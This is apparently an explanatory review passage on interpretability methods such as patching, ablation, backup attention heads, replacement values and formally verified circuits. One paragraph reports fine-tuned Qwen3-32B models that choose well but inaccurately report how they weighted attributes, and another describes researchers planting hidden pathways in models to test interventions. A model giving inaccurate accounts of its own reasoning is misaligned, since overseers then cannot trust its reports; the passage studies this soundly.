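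Language models can also explain their own choices in words, and patching can test these explanations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. All the versions chose well, but only some answered accurately.

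The researchers tested whether the choices and the reports had a common source with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. They scored the parts added to each model in training twice, once for making choices and once for reporting preferences, and compared the two sets of scores. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 in the 32 accurate models and 0.08 in the 32 inaccurate ones. The ranges overlapped, so the test can distinguish groups of models but can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded in what drove its choice.

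### When other components make up the difference

Removing a component can have little effect even if the model was using it. The standard example uses the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

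These backups resemble the runners-up in a max-pooling layer. One remedy is to freeze the other components at their original values. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the eight backups at their values from the intact run, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

Researchers don't usually know the backups in advance. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the main heads in place and then without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disturbance.

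Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied this main signal gradually, from its original value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of components in later layers. For 68 of the 81 they tested, a straight line with a clearly non-zero slope fitted the results:

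```
contribution of a later component  =  constant  +  slope * λ
```

The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution to the correct verdict rose steadily as the main signal weakened. One component in Qwen2.5-7B went from lowering the correct verdict's lead by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7, but only when the researchers pushed the signal well beyond its value for the opposite statement. If a component had been inactive until the main signal failed, its contribution would have stayed level and then risen suddenly. The lines also predicted results at intermediate values not used to fit them.

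Most of this evidence comes from one task. In a smaller test on the "Mary and John" sentences, seven of ten heads fitted the pattern. The evidence doesn't necessarily conflict with Gong and colleagues' results, because a backup whose contribution rises steadily as the main heads weaken also has a negative slope. Under either explanation, a small effect after an intervention doesn't show that the component, or the word whose information it carried, was unimportant in the original run.

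### States the model never produces

Patching can create internal states that no real input would produce, much as removal tests create unfamiliar inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

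Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, since the intervention may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which interventions had relied on them.

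Measuring how far a patched activation lay from natural ones did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the activations in these interventions tended to be closer to natural ones than those in interventions that succeeded properly. Liu and Chen instead restrict every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer then no longer scores highest, it depended on unusual activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, as long as the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range.

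The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A refined version first moves the activity closer to natural combinations. It scored between 0.73 and 0.85 in several of these cases, but 0.48 on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers therefore have no dependable test for this kind of pathway.

It is uncertain how often the problem occurs when no one has planted it. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task, but only for an intervention that Liu and Chen had trained to succeed without using the directions that normally carry the information. These checks could also have missed unusual combinations of neuron activations.

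Trained interventions are the riskiest, because training rewards any pathway that produces the expected answer. On the "he" or "she" task, when planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of one widely used method's successes went through those pathways. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share to under 5% in GPT-2. A simpler precaution is to copy a whole activation from a real run on a very similar input. The model produced that activation itself, though never in combination with the rest of the run it is copied into.

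### Choosing a replacement value

Instead of copying an activation from another run, researchers often set it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ahmad and colleagues show why these replacements can give different results. If a neuron has the value a on one input and a′ on its counterpart, any replacement v corresponds to a point on the same scale as before:

```
λ  =  2 * (m - v) / (a' - a)          where m = (a + a') / 2
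```

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. Setting it to 0 gives λ = −4, which is far past its value for the false statement, so a researcher who treated zero as "no information" would be giving the model an exaggerated signal for "false". Setting it to its average over many inputs is close to neutral overall, but not necessarily for each pair.

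The choice of replacement values can decide whether an explanation passes a test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits, subnetworks said to carry out a particular behaviour, by replacing everything outside them with values from altered prompts. When the researchers used averages instead, circuits for completing program documentation scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. Other findings do not depend on this choice. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Disabling the attention heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt.

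Even a finding that holds across several replacement values may not be specific to the task being studied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions whether they used zeros or averages as replacements, but two methods of scoring components found circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components. With one of the methods, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. A large drop in accuracy after an intervention may mean that the component is needed for almost every task, so researchers need to measure the effect on unrelated tasks too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and repeating the test on new examples.

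### Circuits with proved guarantees

A verifier can prove that a result holds for a whole range of values instead of testing a few. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits by joining two copies of a network. The first copy processes any input within a stated range and supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. In the second copy, the circuit processes the original input with these outside values in place. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every input in the range, the second copy's output stays within a set tolerance of the original output.

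The search for a small circuit tests components one at a time, just as the search for a minimal explanation tests inputs. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits met the guarantee when the search used zeros, averages or a proof for its checks.

| Images | Zeros | Averages | Proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 12 minutes |
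| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 48 minutes |
| Taxiway camera | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The searches that used zeros and averages took less than a second, but the circuits they produced often failed for other values. The circuits with a proven guarantee were similar in size.

A circuit proved valid may still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one unit carries the answer and two others carry the same irrelevant signal, with effects that cancel each other out. Removing only one of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components never invalidates a valid circuit. They also give conditions under which combining guarantees about inputs and patched values ensures this property.

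These experiments use small image classifiers from the verification literature, and the proofs concern internal components rather than words or pixels. In a large language model, researchers can still patch in both directions and try several replacements, but they cannot yet prove that the result would hold for every other replacement value.
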